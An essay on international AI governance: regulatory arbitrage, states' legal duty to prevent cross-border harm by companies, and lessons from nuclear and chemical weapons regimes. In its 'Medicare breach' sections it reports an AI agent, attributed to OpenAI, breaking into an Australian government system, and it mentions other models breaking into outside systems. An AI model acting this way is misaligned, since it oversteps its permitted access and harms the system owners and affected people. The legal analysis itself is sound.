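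A fine equal to the harm a lax country causes others would make it weigh all of H instead of only its own share. Compensating the victims is less suitable for a weakest-link problem, because a country that is sure of compensation has little reason to protect itself, and every country's protection is needed. Varian recommends a standard of due care, under which only those who fall short pay. No authority can routinely fine states in this way, though financial blacklists impose a comparable cost on countries with weak money-laundering controls.

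### What banks did when rules differed

Choosing a country for its lighter rules is called regulatory arbitrage, and the best evidence on it comes from banking. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2011) combined three worldwide surveys of banking rules with data on lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. Their main analysis used about 14,000 observations and controlled for income, distance, common language, the quality of legal institutions and fixed differences between countries.

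Money tended to move from strict countries to lenient ones. Other things being equal, foreign bank claims grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than in the country with the most. This is a large effect, since average growth in the sample was 2.89% a year. Outflows grew about 1 point faster from countries whose capital rules were one standard deviation stricter, a typical difference between countries. Houston and colleagues also found that, among 301 large banks, those from strict countries were more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in a lenient one.

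Lenient rules had a much stronger effect when the recipient country also had secure property rights, good protection for lenders and shared credit information. In a separate analysis, inflows grew about 6 points faster where lenders' legal rights were one standard deviation stronger. That is more than twice the difference in growth between the most and least restrictive countries.

Another possible explanation is that incoming capital led governments to loosen their regulations. Houston and colleagues tested for this by predicting the rules from factors such as latitude and ethnic diversity, which they assumed had no direct effect on bank flows, and got similar results. That assumption is open to doubt, because geography and ethnic divisions could influence lending in ways other than through regulation. Still, the results held when they looked at changes within countries over time.

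The movement may not have done harm. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Taboada, 2015) describes a study of how differences in regulation affect takeovers of foreign banks and the share prices of the banks involved. Taboada's co-author, Karolyi, concluded from it that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern.

An AI company looking for lighter rules probably resembles these banks. It also wants reliable courts and electricity, so a poor country cannot attract large data centres just by abolishing its access rules. Smugglers, by contrast, may prefer a country with weak institutions because its customs officers are less likely to check. Someone downloading a model needs no institutions at all. Gomes argues that restricting access can push users into unsupervised channels, including open models on their own machines. The smuggling case partly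 supports this, but it doesn't show how many chips would have reached forbidden buyers without controls.

### Few countries make frontier AI

The twenty-country example may exaggerate the problem, because very few countries make the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places most development of these models in the United States and China. It puts France and Canada below the frontier because models from their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall short of it in estimated training compute.

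If there are only two countries and each has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. If one country's chance rises to 10%, the total rises to about 11%, and the other country can bring it down only to 10%, even with perfect controls. A small number of makers therefore makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also leaves a careful country with almost no way to compensate for a careless one.

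However, a large state may have enough at stake to act alone. Blomquist and colleagues note that some states could provide a global benefit whatever others do. In the enforcement condition, the United States has a large s because much of the harm from misuse would fall on Americans, and a large b because it is competing with China for commercial and military advantage.

Control over a scarce input can also outweigh laxity elsewhere. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. When several countries offer the same thing, such as rented computing power, a forbidden buyer needs only one lax country. But training a model depends on every stage of the supply chain, so a strict state that controls the only supplier at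 one stage can stop the buyer there, unless someone diverts the goods.

This protection weakens once a model is finished. If open models stay close behind the best closed ones, abilities that only two countries can produce today may soon be available for download. Schwab and colleagues found few binding rules outside the frontier countries that would apply if development spread. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had provisions in at least three of four areas, which ranged from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none required developers to evaluate their models. These gaps matter less while none of the twenty has a frontier developer, though several could already host data centres or resellers.

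### When companies apply one market's rules everywhere

Strict rules can also spread. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains that ambitious EU product standards raise standards in other markets, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Companies may find it cheaper to make one product that meets the rules of the strictest large market than to make several versions. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in aviation, where the United States influences safety standards abroad by refusing entry to airlines that don't meet its own.

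Whether strict AI rules in one country spread to others depends on whether companies can comply there without changing what they do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Joel Christoph, an AI policy writer, that they often can. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to meet European privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give its full safety documents only to Europeans. Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) describes a developer's choice between a compliance package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere could also use.

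Schwab and colleagues also report Iradukunda's opposing argument that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models could become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market is expensive. This seems right for safety training, which is part of the model wherever customers use it. But signing is voluntary, and the European Commission publishes a list of the companies that have signed. In September the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unclear under the EU's AI Act.

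Rules about customers are easier to apply differently in each country. A cloud company can ask for proof of ownership in Germany and accept a credit card elsewhere. This can still be difficult, as Anthropic's response to the June order on foreign nationals showed, though that order came from Anthropic's home state and covered only two models.

The Brussels effect also gives developers that don't need European customers no commercial reason to follow European rules, and a single one of them could release a dangerous model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) accepts that full agreement is unrealistic and suggests that common minimum rules in the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter arbitrage. That is plausible for companies that need large markets or American chips. But such rules would do little about open weights unless the third jurisdiction were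 China, since Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models.

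## The general legal duty to stop companies from harming other states

A government that gains little from enforcing access rules may still have a legal duty to enforce them. But a state is not normally legally responsible for what a company does, so Australia cannot hold the United States responsible for the Medicare break-in itself. That would change if American officials had ordered OpenAI's test or later adopted the result as their own, but nothing suggests that they did either.

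A victim state therefore has to point to something the other government itself did or failed to do. The International Court of Justice applied this to companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court explained that when a state fails to regulate private polluters, the wrong is the state's own failure, so nobody needs to show that the polluters acted on its behalf.

A state's failure to act is wrongful only if it had a duty to act, and due diligence doesn't create that duty. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) explains that due diligence is the standard for how hard a state must try to comply with some other rule. Anyone making a legal claim about AI therefore has to identify that rule first.

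### Where the duty comes from

The *Alabama* case is one of the oldest and one of the closest to a company selling dangerous technology abroad. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government, which moved to detain the ship only after it had sailed. It captured or sank dozens of Northern merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. The tribunal had a written rule to apply, because the two governments had agreed by treaty in 1871 that a neutral state must use due diligence to keep such ships from leaving port.

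No such treaty rule applied in the *Trail Smelter* case, in which fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice treats the award as the first recognition of a duty to prevent environmental harm across borders.

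The same court gave the duty its broadest wording in *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and nobody proved who had laid them. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because it watched the strait so closely, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. They said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers cite this wording in disputes about hacking because it does not mention fumes or physical damage.

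*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The court held that a state must adopt suitable laws, enforce them vigilantly and monitor operators, including private ones. It also held that a state has not been diligent if it approves a project that could do significant harm across a border without first assessing that harm. Argentina lost most of its case. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but did not find that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river.

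The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) turned this kind of reasoning into general rules for activities that are lawful but dangerous. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission chose not to list the activities, because new technology would soon make any list out of date and because the danger depends mostly on how people use a thing. States at risk have a right to take part in managing the risk, but they have no veto. If two states could both regulate an activity, the state where it takes place has priority. In the Megaspeed arrangement, that would put the duty on Malaysia, where the chips are, ahead of Singapore.

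Article 1 limits the draft to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which is a serious obstacle for AI cases. The Commission wanted to keep out harm from monetary and economic policy, but the wording also excludes a good deal of AI harm. An AI-run attack that switches off a hospital's ventilators would probably count, while stolen records or a flood of false news probably would not. The articles also remain a draft, and no UN treaty had come of them by July 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015).

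### What a state owes when it sponsors a seabed miner

The most detailed ruling on states and private companies comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it and takes responsibility for making sure it follows the rules. The International Seabed Authority, which all parties to the convention belong to, writes those rules and signs the contracts. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, were each sponsoring a company's application when they asked the Authority to defer the applications, according to the American Society of International Law (2011). In March 2010 Nauru, which has about ten thousand people, asked the Authority to seek a legal opinion because it was worried about what a sponsor might have to pay.

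A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea replied unanimously in its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, that a state that sponsors a company has an obligation of conduct. The state must "deploy adequate means", "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost" to make the company comply, but it does not have to guarantee compliance. The judges sought a middle course because they thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company, but also unsatisfactory to let the state rely on the rule that the company's acts are not the state's own.

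The care a state must take can change over time and depends on the danger involved. Measures that were once diligent may no longer be enough when scientists learn more, and mining a deposit calls for more care than looking for one. By the same reasoning, a government would owe more care over an AI agent with unrestricted internet access than over a chatbot that can only produce text.

According to ITLOS, the sponsoring state needs laws and regulations, and administrative measures to make companies obey them, which may include active supervision. These must be in force for as long as the mining contract is, and the state should keep them under review. A private contract between the state and the company doesn't satisfy the duty, because outsiders could not invoke it against the state and might not even be able to read it. By this standard, a government that relied on voluntary safety tests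 or an unpublished agreement with an AI developer would fall short.

The judges also held poorer sponsoring states to the same general standard as richer ones. Otherwise, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. Banks practise the same kind of regulatory arbitrage, as do shipowners who register vessels in lenient countries under "flags of convenience". The one exception is that the duty to take precautions against uncertain dangers may be stricter for developed states, because the text that sets out this duty refers to each state's capabilities.

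ITLOS's answer on compensation favoured Nauru. A sponsor owes compensation only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused damage, and the claimant must prove the causal link. A sponsor that took all necessary and appropriate measures owes nothing, even if the company is bankrupt and the victims go uncompensated. ITLOS rejected several governments' argument that the sponsor should then cover the shortfall, and suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund. Tran considers similar pooled funds for AI harm, drawing on schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, but sees rivalry between states as a major obstacle.

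The analogy with AI is imperfect, mostly because the treaty requires a seabed miner to have a sponsor before starting work, and an international body sets the rules that the sponsor has to enforce. An AI company needs no sponsor, and no such body exists for AI. Without common rules, a court would have to decide what a diligent government should have demanded of an AI company. But the judges based their account of due diligence partly on *Pulp Mills* and the Commission's 2001 draft, so much of it would make sense outside mining.

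### What the climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice relied on the seabed opinion when it set out states' duties on climate change. It said a diligent state must have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement that covers private as well as public operators, and must be vigilant in making that system work. A state may therefore be responsible if it fails to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. The court said that granting fossil fuel exploration licences could also be a breach.

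Two points would help a state that wanted to complain about AI. Due diligence requires a government to seek out the science it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, rather than wait for it. The court also expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk, with allowance for cost and for what each state can afford.

The court also said that a state can be responsible for failing in its duty even if no harm follows. The state must then stop the breach and, in appropriate cases, offer assurances that it won't repeat it. Only compensation and other reparation require proof that the breach caused harm. Under the seabed convention, however, a sponsoring state is liable only if there is damage.

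The opinion is not binding, although Linklaters' *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion finds States have binding legal obligations* (2025) credits it with "substantial legal and moral weight". It also covers companies in less detail than an advisory opinion that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued three weeks earlier. That opinion specified laws that states must pass, including laws that make companies carry out due diligence themselves, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. Both opinions concern the climate, where the duty to prevent harm was already well established. Neither settles whether a state has the same duty when the harm travels through a computer network.

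### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

Governments have argued for years about this duty as it relates to ordinary hackers. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group presented this as a voluntary norm. Some governments say it restates a binding rule, while others say no such rule exists.

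*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counts more than 25 states that had referred to due diligence in cyberspace as binding by 2023. The states it names and the main dissenters are listed below.

| Position in 2023 | States |
|---|---|
| The duty is binding | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland |
| There is no binding duty, or not yet | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
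| Undecided | Canada |

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, which is among the dissenters. Many of the rest are based in China, which is on neither list.

Most states in the first group rely on *Corfu Channel*. The sceptics answer that Albania had conceded the principle, so the court stated it without hearing argument on it. Heathcote adds that the case was about a specific right, that of ships to pass through another country's waters. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the court expressly left open whether states have a general duty to prevent private wrongs. Customary law consists of rules that bind because states follow them in the belief that the law requires it, so a customary duty needs evidence of state practice. The United States maintains that this evidence is missing. Only Costa Rica and Norway apply the line of environmental cases that began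 with *Trail Smelter* to cyberspace.

Governments also have practical reasons to support or oppose a binding duty. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the company that runs the Colonial oil pipeline in the United States. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that Russia had "some responsibility" because the group was based there. A binding duty would give such a statement legal force. It might also allow the victim state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to pressure another state to comply. That worries governments, because nobody has settled how much the duty requires, and a country that rejects the duty will see the countermeasure as the first breach.

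I think the sceptics have the stronger argument about proof, because one broad sentence from a 1949 case and a set of national statements are thin support for a rule covering everything that leaves a country's networks. But the support is growing, and the disagreement is narrower than the table suggests. The United States accepts, as a matter of policy, that a state must take reasonable steps once another state notifies it of harmful activity on its territory.

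### What a victim state would have to show

Knowledge is the most disputed part of the test. New Zealand says that any binding duty should apply only if a state actually knows of the harmful activity, typically because the victim has told it. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland would also hold a state responsible if it should have known. The "should have known" standard helps victims, who can rarely prove what officials in another country knew. It may also require a government to make basic enquiries, at least after public reports of trouble.

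The harm, or the risk of it, must also be serious enough for the duty to apply. Japan and Romania refer to "serious adverse consequences" for other states, while the threshold in environmental law is "significant" harm. In assessing the duty to prevent harm, the International Court of Justice considers probability and severity together, so a severe but unlikely harm can count as much as a minor but probable one. This matters for AI because the gravest projected harms are also the most uncertain. The court added that states should not put off precautions merely because the science is uncertain.

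A poor country need not do as much as a rich one, but it must do something. For cyberattacks, the minimum might be a few named officials who can respond when another state reports one. For AI, a country with many data centres and few inspectors could argue that it did what it could afford, but it would have trouble explaining why it sought to attract data centres without hiring more inspectors.

The remaining question is whether the state took reasonable measures, and experts disagree about what this duty requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that a state must act to stop an attack but need not monitor its networks to prevent one. Others argue for continuous vigilance, including criminal laws, mandatory reporting by companies and some monitoring. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* warns that authoritarian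 governments could use a duty to monitor as an excuse for surveillance.

### The Medicare breach

Australia would probably lose a claim for compensation against the United States over the Medicare breach. Even if OpenAI's agent ran on American machines and Australia could persuade a court that the duty binds in cyberspace, it would still have to show that American officials knew, or should have known, of the danger. OpenAI itself did not notice the break-in for nearly eight weeks. Other agents had already misbehaved that spring, but the companies disclosed those cases only later. Australia's published position, from 2020, refers to a state that is "aware" of a wrongful act, which would make it awkward for Australia to argue for a looser standard.

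That defence has since become much weaker. Several American companies have reported that their models broke into outside systems, and the FBI knew of one such case in July. If an American AI agent enters a foreign health system in 2027, the United States could hardly say that nobody had foreseen it. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by people at the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that foreseeability matters because state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, and agents may act unpredictably. It says the duty "arguably" extends to an agent that malfunctions as well as to one that somebody misuses.

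The harm was also small and not physical. The agent read internal files and wrote one test file to a server. Australia therefore can't rely on the Commission's 2001 draft and is left with *Corfu Channel*, under which it could argue that the intrusion violated its rights over a government system, whatever the damage. France takes a similar view, holding that a state is in breach if it fails to end an operation that would violate another country's sovereignty had the state carried it out itself. But the operation was already over by the time anyone told Australia.

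Australia's case is stronger on reasonable measures. The United States has more capacity to supervise AI companies than any other country, and OpenAI could have used ordinary precautions such as live monitoring. But it is hard to prove that a rule requiring such precautions would have prevented the breach. A list of approved websites might have failed, because the list for an agent researching public spending on medicine could well have included the Medicare statistics portal. Live monitoring would have had the best chance of preventing it, if someone had been watching closely enough to interrupt the agent in time.

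A demand for assurances that the breach won't happen again would avoid the problem of causation, because it requires only a breach. But Australia would have trouble finding a court to hear it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, so the court could hear the claim only if the United States consented or a treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The duty is more useful to Australia in negotiations, particularly if Australia formally notifies the United States next time, which would remove any doubt about whether the United States knew.

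### An open-weight release

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a criminal in a second country uses a copy to shut down a water utility in a third. The damage is physical, so the hardest objection to the Medicare claim doesn't apply. The criminal's own state has the most obvious duty to act. The claim against the developer's home state has to rest on that state allowing the release, much as Britain's fault lay in letting the *Alabama* sail. But Britain had received a warning about a particular ship and buyer. Published weights are available to everyone, and the home state may never hear of the criminal.

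If the duty only requires states to stop attacks they know about, the claim fails, because by the time the state learns of an attack, nobody can take back the criminal's copy of the model. The victim needs the broader version of the duty, which requires prevention, and its best argument is that the home state never assessed the risk. *Pulp Mills* treats a failure to assess as a failure of diligence. ITLOS held that a state cannot disregard "plausible indications of potential risks", and the climate opinion adopted that wording. A government that has seen credible evidence that a model can help attackers, and still lets the developer publish it untested, would struggle to show that it had been diligent.

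A state could avoid responsibility for cross-border harm by testing an AI model before allowing its release. Customary law doesn't fix what an assessment must contain, and the duty is to take reasonable care. A state that tested the model carefully, weighed the benefits to hospitals and universities, and allowed the release would have done its duty even if somebody later misused the model. A superficial test might be harder to defend. The International Court of Justice has said of one climate duty that passing a measure as a mere formality is not enough.

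Most claims for compensation would fail on causation. The criminal made a free choice, might have managed without the model and might have used a different one. According to the International Court of Justice, other causes don't automatically excuse a state, but the link between its breach and the harm must be "sufficiently direct and certain". In climate cases, scientists can at least calculate each country's share of past emissions, but nobody keeps comparable records of whose model an attacker used.

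Investigators could identify the main model behind the abuse images made with Stable Diffusion, which is unusual. Even so, a victim state suing Britain, Stability AI's home state, would have to show that British officials should have foreseen the abuse in 2022. That state would also need a rule covering grave harm done through images, which the Commission's draft does not cover. A complaint that a state still has no rule on model releases would face fewer of these problems because it would not depend on tracing any one crime. It would still need a court willing to extend the duty of prevention from cases about rivers and smelters to software.

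### Applying the duty through computing providers

A state could try to meet the duty by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 proposal, applies this idea to hacking, influence campaigns and surveillance that stay below the level of illegal force but together put pressure on another country. The providers would have no duty under international law, but their government would require them to identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity and, in defined cases, suspend access. The requirements would become stricter as the likely harm, the provider's knowledge, its control over the machines and its leverage over the customer increased.

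These factors are close to the ones a court would examine, so a government with such rules would have a good defense against a charge of negligence. The records could also help a victim prove causation. But reports from providers would give the government knowledge that obliges it to act. If only actual knowledge counts, a state can limit its obligations by not collecting reports. The climate opinion's duty to seek information would remove that incentive if courts extended it beyond the environment.

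The approach would also miss the two cases above. A cloud provider checking OpenAI in June would have found a well-known customer doing ordinary research, and someone running a small open model at home doesn't need a cloud provider. It works best for large rented workloads, such as a foreign group training its own model or running thousands of agents. The proposal doesn't specify which activities a provider should report, and a state could set thresholds so high that almost nothing qualified. Other states currently have little basis in international law for objecting. In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council dealt with a similar uncertainty about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by ordering every state to pass and enforce laws on them.

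## Nuclear and weapons rules: states ordered to pass and enforce laws

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that a single international organisation control all of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and rejected the plan. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) contrasts it with the bargain that President Eisenhower offered in 1953, under which countries would share peaceful nuclear technology and give up seeking the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries keep to this bargain. It has no authority over companies, which remain under their own governments. Later rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also leave governments to regulate companies.

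### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty reaches a company

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognises five of them as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and the rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Article III.2 forbids parties to provide a country outside the five with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing weapons-usable material, unless the material involved comes under international inspection. Suppose a German company wants to sell parts for a uranium enrichment plant in Brazil. The treaty binds Germany, and German law forbids the company to export the parts without a licence. Licensing officials check the parts against a control list and ask Brazil's government for assurances. After delivery, IAEA inspectors check the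 uranium that passes through the plant. If the company ships the parts without a licence, German prosecutors can charge it.

The treaty doesn't specify which equipment is "especially designed or prepared", so a group of supplier governments, the Zangger Committee, published a list in 1974. That year India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test led to the creation of a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which issued guidelines in 1978 and added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, in 1992. The lists have no legal force of their own, so each member government has to write them into its export rules.

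Buyers have often obtained equipment before the lists covered it. In 1978 Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, was buying inverters from a factory in England. Inverters control the speed of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for fuel or bombs. Britain added inverters to its export rules only after a member of parliament had asked about the sale, and by then some had already left the country.

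Inspection works like an audit. Each plant operator measures its nuclear material and reports to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. They calculate a figure for material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.6 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.4 kg. The gap could be measurement error or plutonium stuck in pipes. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the rough amount from which someone could make a bomb, so a gap of 0.4 kg needs an explanation but is not an emergency.

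An audit of declared material can miss a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a hidden weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that choose to accept it also report on factories that make key centrifuge parts and on certain exports.

The IAEA cannot punish a state that cheats. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that each member state then has to apply. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspections then confirmed violations. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed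 its sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying. The inspectors were good at verifying the tip and, for a while, the deal, but they depended on others to discover the programme and enforce the rules.

### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network got around most of this system. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm helping to develop centrifuges, and took designs back to Pakistan. He built the country's enrichment programme on them and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

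Libya needed thousands of machined parts. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman working from Dubai, ordered fourteen types of part from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time). A Swiss engineer advised the factory. Between December 2002 and August 2003, Scomi sent four consignments to a trading firm in Dubai. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

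American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In October 2003 the German owner of the ship, the *BBC China*, agreed to divert it to Taranto, Italy, where officials found five containers of the parts. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

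Malaysian police concluded that Scomi had broken no law. Malaysia had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, but it had no export law covering such equipment. The company needed no licence, so no official had a reason to ask who would finally use the parts. An ordinary IAEA inspection would not have found anything either, because inspectors counted uranium and plutonium and the factory contained neither. On paper the customer was in Dubai, so even a licensing office would have had to look past the first buyer to find the end user. The police detained Tahir from 2004 to 2008 under a security law that allowed detention without trial.

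Investigators suspect a similar arrangement in the Megaspeed case, with a Malaysian site, a trading hub and a final user not named in the initial paperwork. But Scomi made the sensitive goods itself, whereas Nvidia's chips are imported.

### What the Security Council ordered

On 28 April 2004, about six months after the interception, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* required every state to have the kind of law that Malaysia had lacked. The Khan case gave supporters a vivid example, but it did not start the process, since President Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003.

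The existing treaties left a gap in how they treated private people. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main promises are ones governments make to one another, though the treaty banning chemical weapons already required governments to pass criminal laws. The *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, is therefore too sweeping when it says that the existing treaties on these weapons do not cover individuals and groups below the level of the state.

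The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. The resolution's main paragraphs begin with "Decides", which marks them as decisions that all members must carry out under Article 25 of the Charter. They therefore bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no national parliament had to ratify the resolution.

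Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The UN Security Council defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, which includes companies as well as terrorist groups.

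Paragraph 3 covers the supply chain. States must account for sensitive items, secure them, protect them physically, and police their borders against smuggling and illicit brokering. They must also control exports, goods passing through their ports, and related financing and transport, check end users, and punish violations. With such controls in 2002, Malaysia would have required Scomi to get permission to ship the parts, at least if officials had recognised them as centrifuge parts. Dubai would have had its own duty to control their onward journey.

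The resolution requires states to have export controls but only "calls upon" them to develop control lists "when necessary". It defines "related materials" as items covered by multilateral treaties or arrangements, or by national lists. A government can therefore formally meet some of its obligations without giving its customs officers a usable list.

These definitions also limit what the resolution could do about AI. If a developer knowingly helped a customer make a nerve agent with its model, paragraph 2 would require the developer's home state to have a law against that assistance. That paragraph is much harder to apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights without knowing who will use them. Paragraph 3 might cover a model as "technology" if a government put it on its control list, but other governments would have no clear duty to list it. In 2022, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament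 chief, urged the committee that oversees the resolution to consider emerging technologies. According to Security Council Report, she said they made it easier for private groups to get the materials and manufacturing techniques for these weapons.

### How long the repair took

The Council gave states six months to submit a first report, but set no deadline for passing the laws. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004, within five months. The United Arab Emirates, through which the Libyan parts had travelled, passed one in 2007. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act came into force in July 2010, more than six years after the resolution and nearly seven after the interception.

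The Malaysian act covers exports, transit, brokering and electronic transfers of technology, and sets long prison terms and heavy fines. An exporter must also notify the authorities about unlisted goods if it knows or suspects that someone will use them for weapons. The trade ministry relied on this provision for its 2025 permit rule on American AI chips. Malaysia had written the law because of centrifuges, but could use it to control AI chips without going back to parliament.

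It is hard to say how much of this was due to the resolution. Malaysia's lower house passed the bill in April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to a nuclear security summit in Washington. American diplomacy may have mattered as much as the legal duty, which had already been in place for six years.

A government can act much faster when the harm falls on its own people. In March 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan enacted a law against chemical weapons in early April. Officials already had something to build on, because Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier. Still, the case fits the earlier condition for when a state benefits from enforcing rules, since Japan bore the harm from the sarin attack, while little of the danger from Libya's centrifuges fell on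 Malaysia.

### What the committee can see

A committee of all fifteen Council members tracks compliance, with help from a group of experts. The Council created the committee for up to two years and has extended its mandate several times, most recently to November 2032. The experts sort information about each country, mostly from its own reports, into a matrix with a field for each requirement. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* page states that these are "not a tool for measuring compliance". An entry usually shows that a country has reported a law or procedure, but can't show whether a prosecutor has ever used the law.

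The latest comprehensive review ended in 2022, after the pandemic had delayed it. In the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), the committee's chair cited it as evidence of significant progress, but said full implementation remained a long-term task. The chair also gave figures as of November 2025:

| What the committee counts | States |
|---|---|
| Have submitted at least one report | 185 of 193 |
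| Have never reported | 8 |
| Have named a contact point | 156 |
| Have submitted a voluntary action plan | 39 |
| Received a visit to help with an action plan in the past year | 4 |

Almost every state has therefore replied to the committee, but only one in five has sent it a plan. The figures do not include the number of illegal shipments the laws have stopped or the number of companies charged. The committee approved a voluntary guide to export controls in September 2025, more than 21 years after the Council made such controls compulsory. The next review should take place before December 2027, according to the United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)* (2022).

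### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to pass laws and subjects private industry to inspections. Under Article VII, each party must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do. It must also apply those laws to its citizens anywhere in the world, and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors.

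A state's duty to apply its laws abroad covers its citizens but not its companies. Under an equivalent rule for AI, an engineer's home state could prosecute them for helping a forbidden customer from an overseas office, but the host state would be responsible for the foreign subsidiary that employed them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial plants as well as military sites. Governments must declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. The threshold for phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that is now an ingredient in plastics, is 30 tonnes a year. Thresholds keep costs down by letting inspectors ignore small laboratories that hold a few grams. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of another member. According to Wasil and colleagues, these inspections can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the inspected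 state cannot refuse. No state had requested one by 2024, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and the accused may retaliate.

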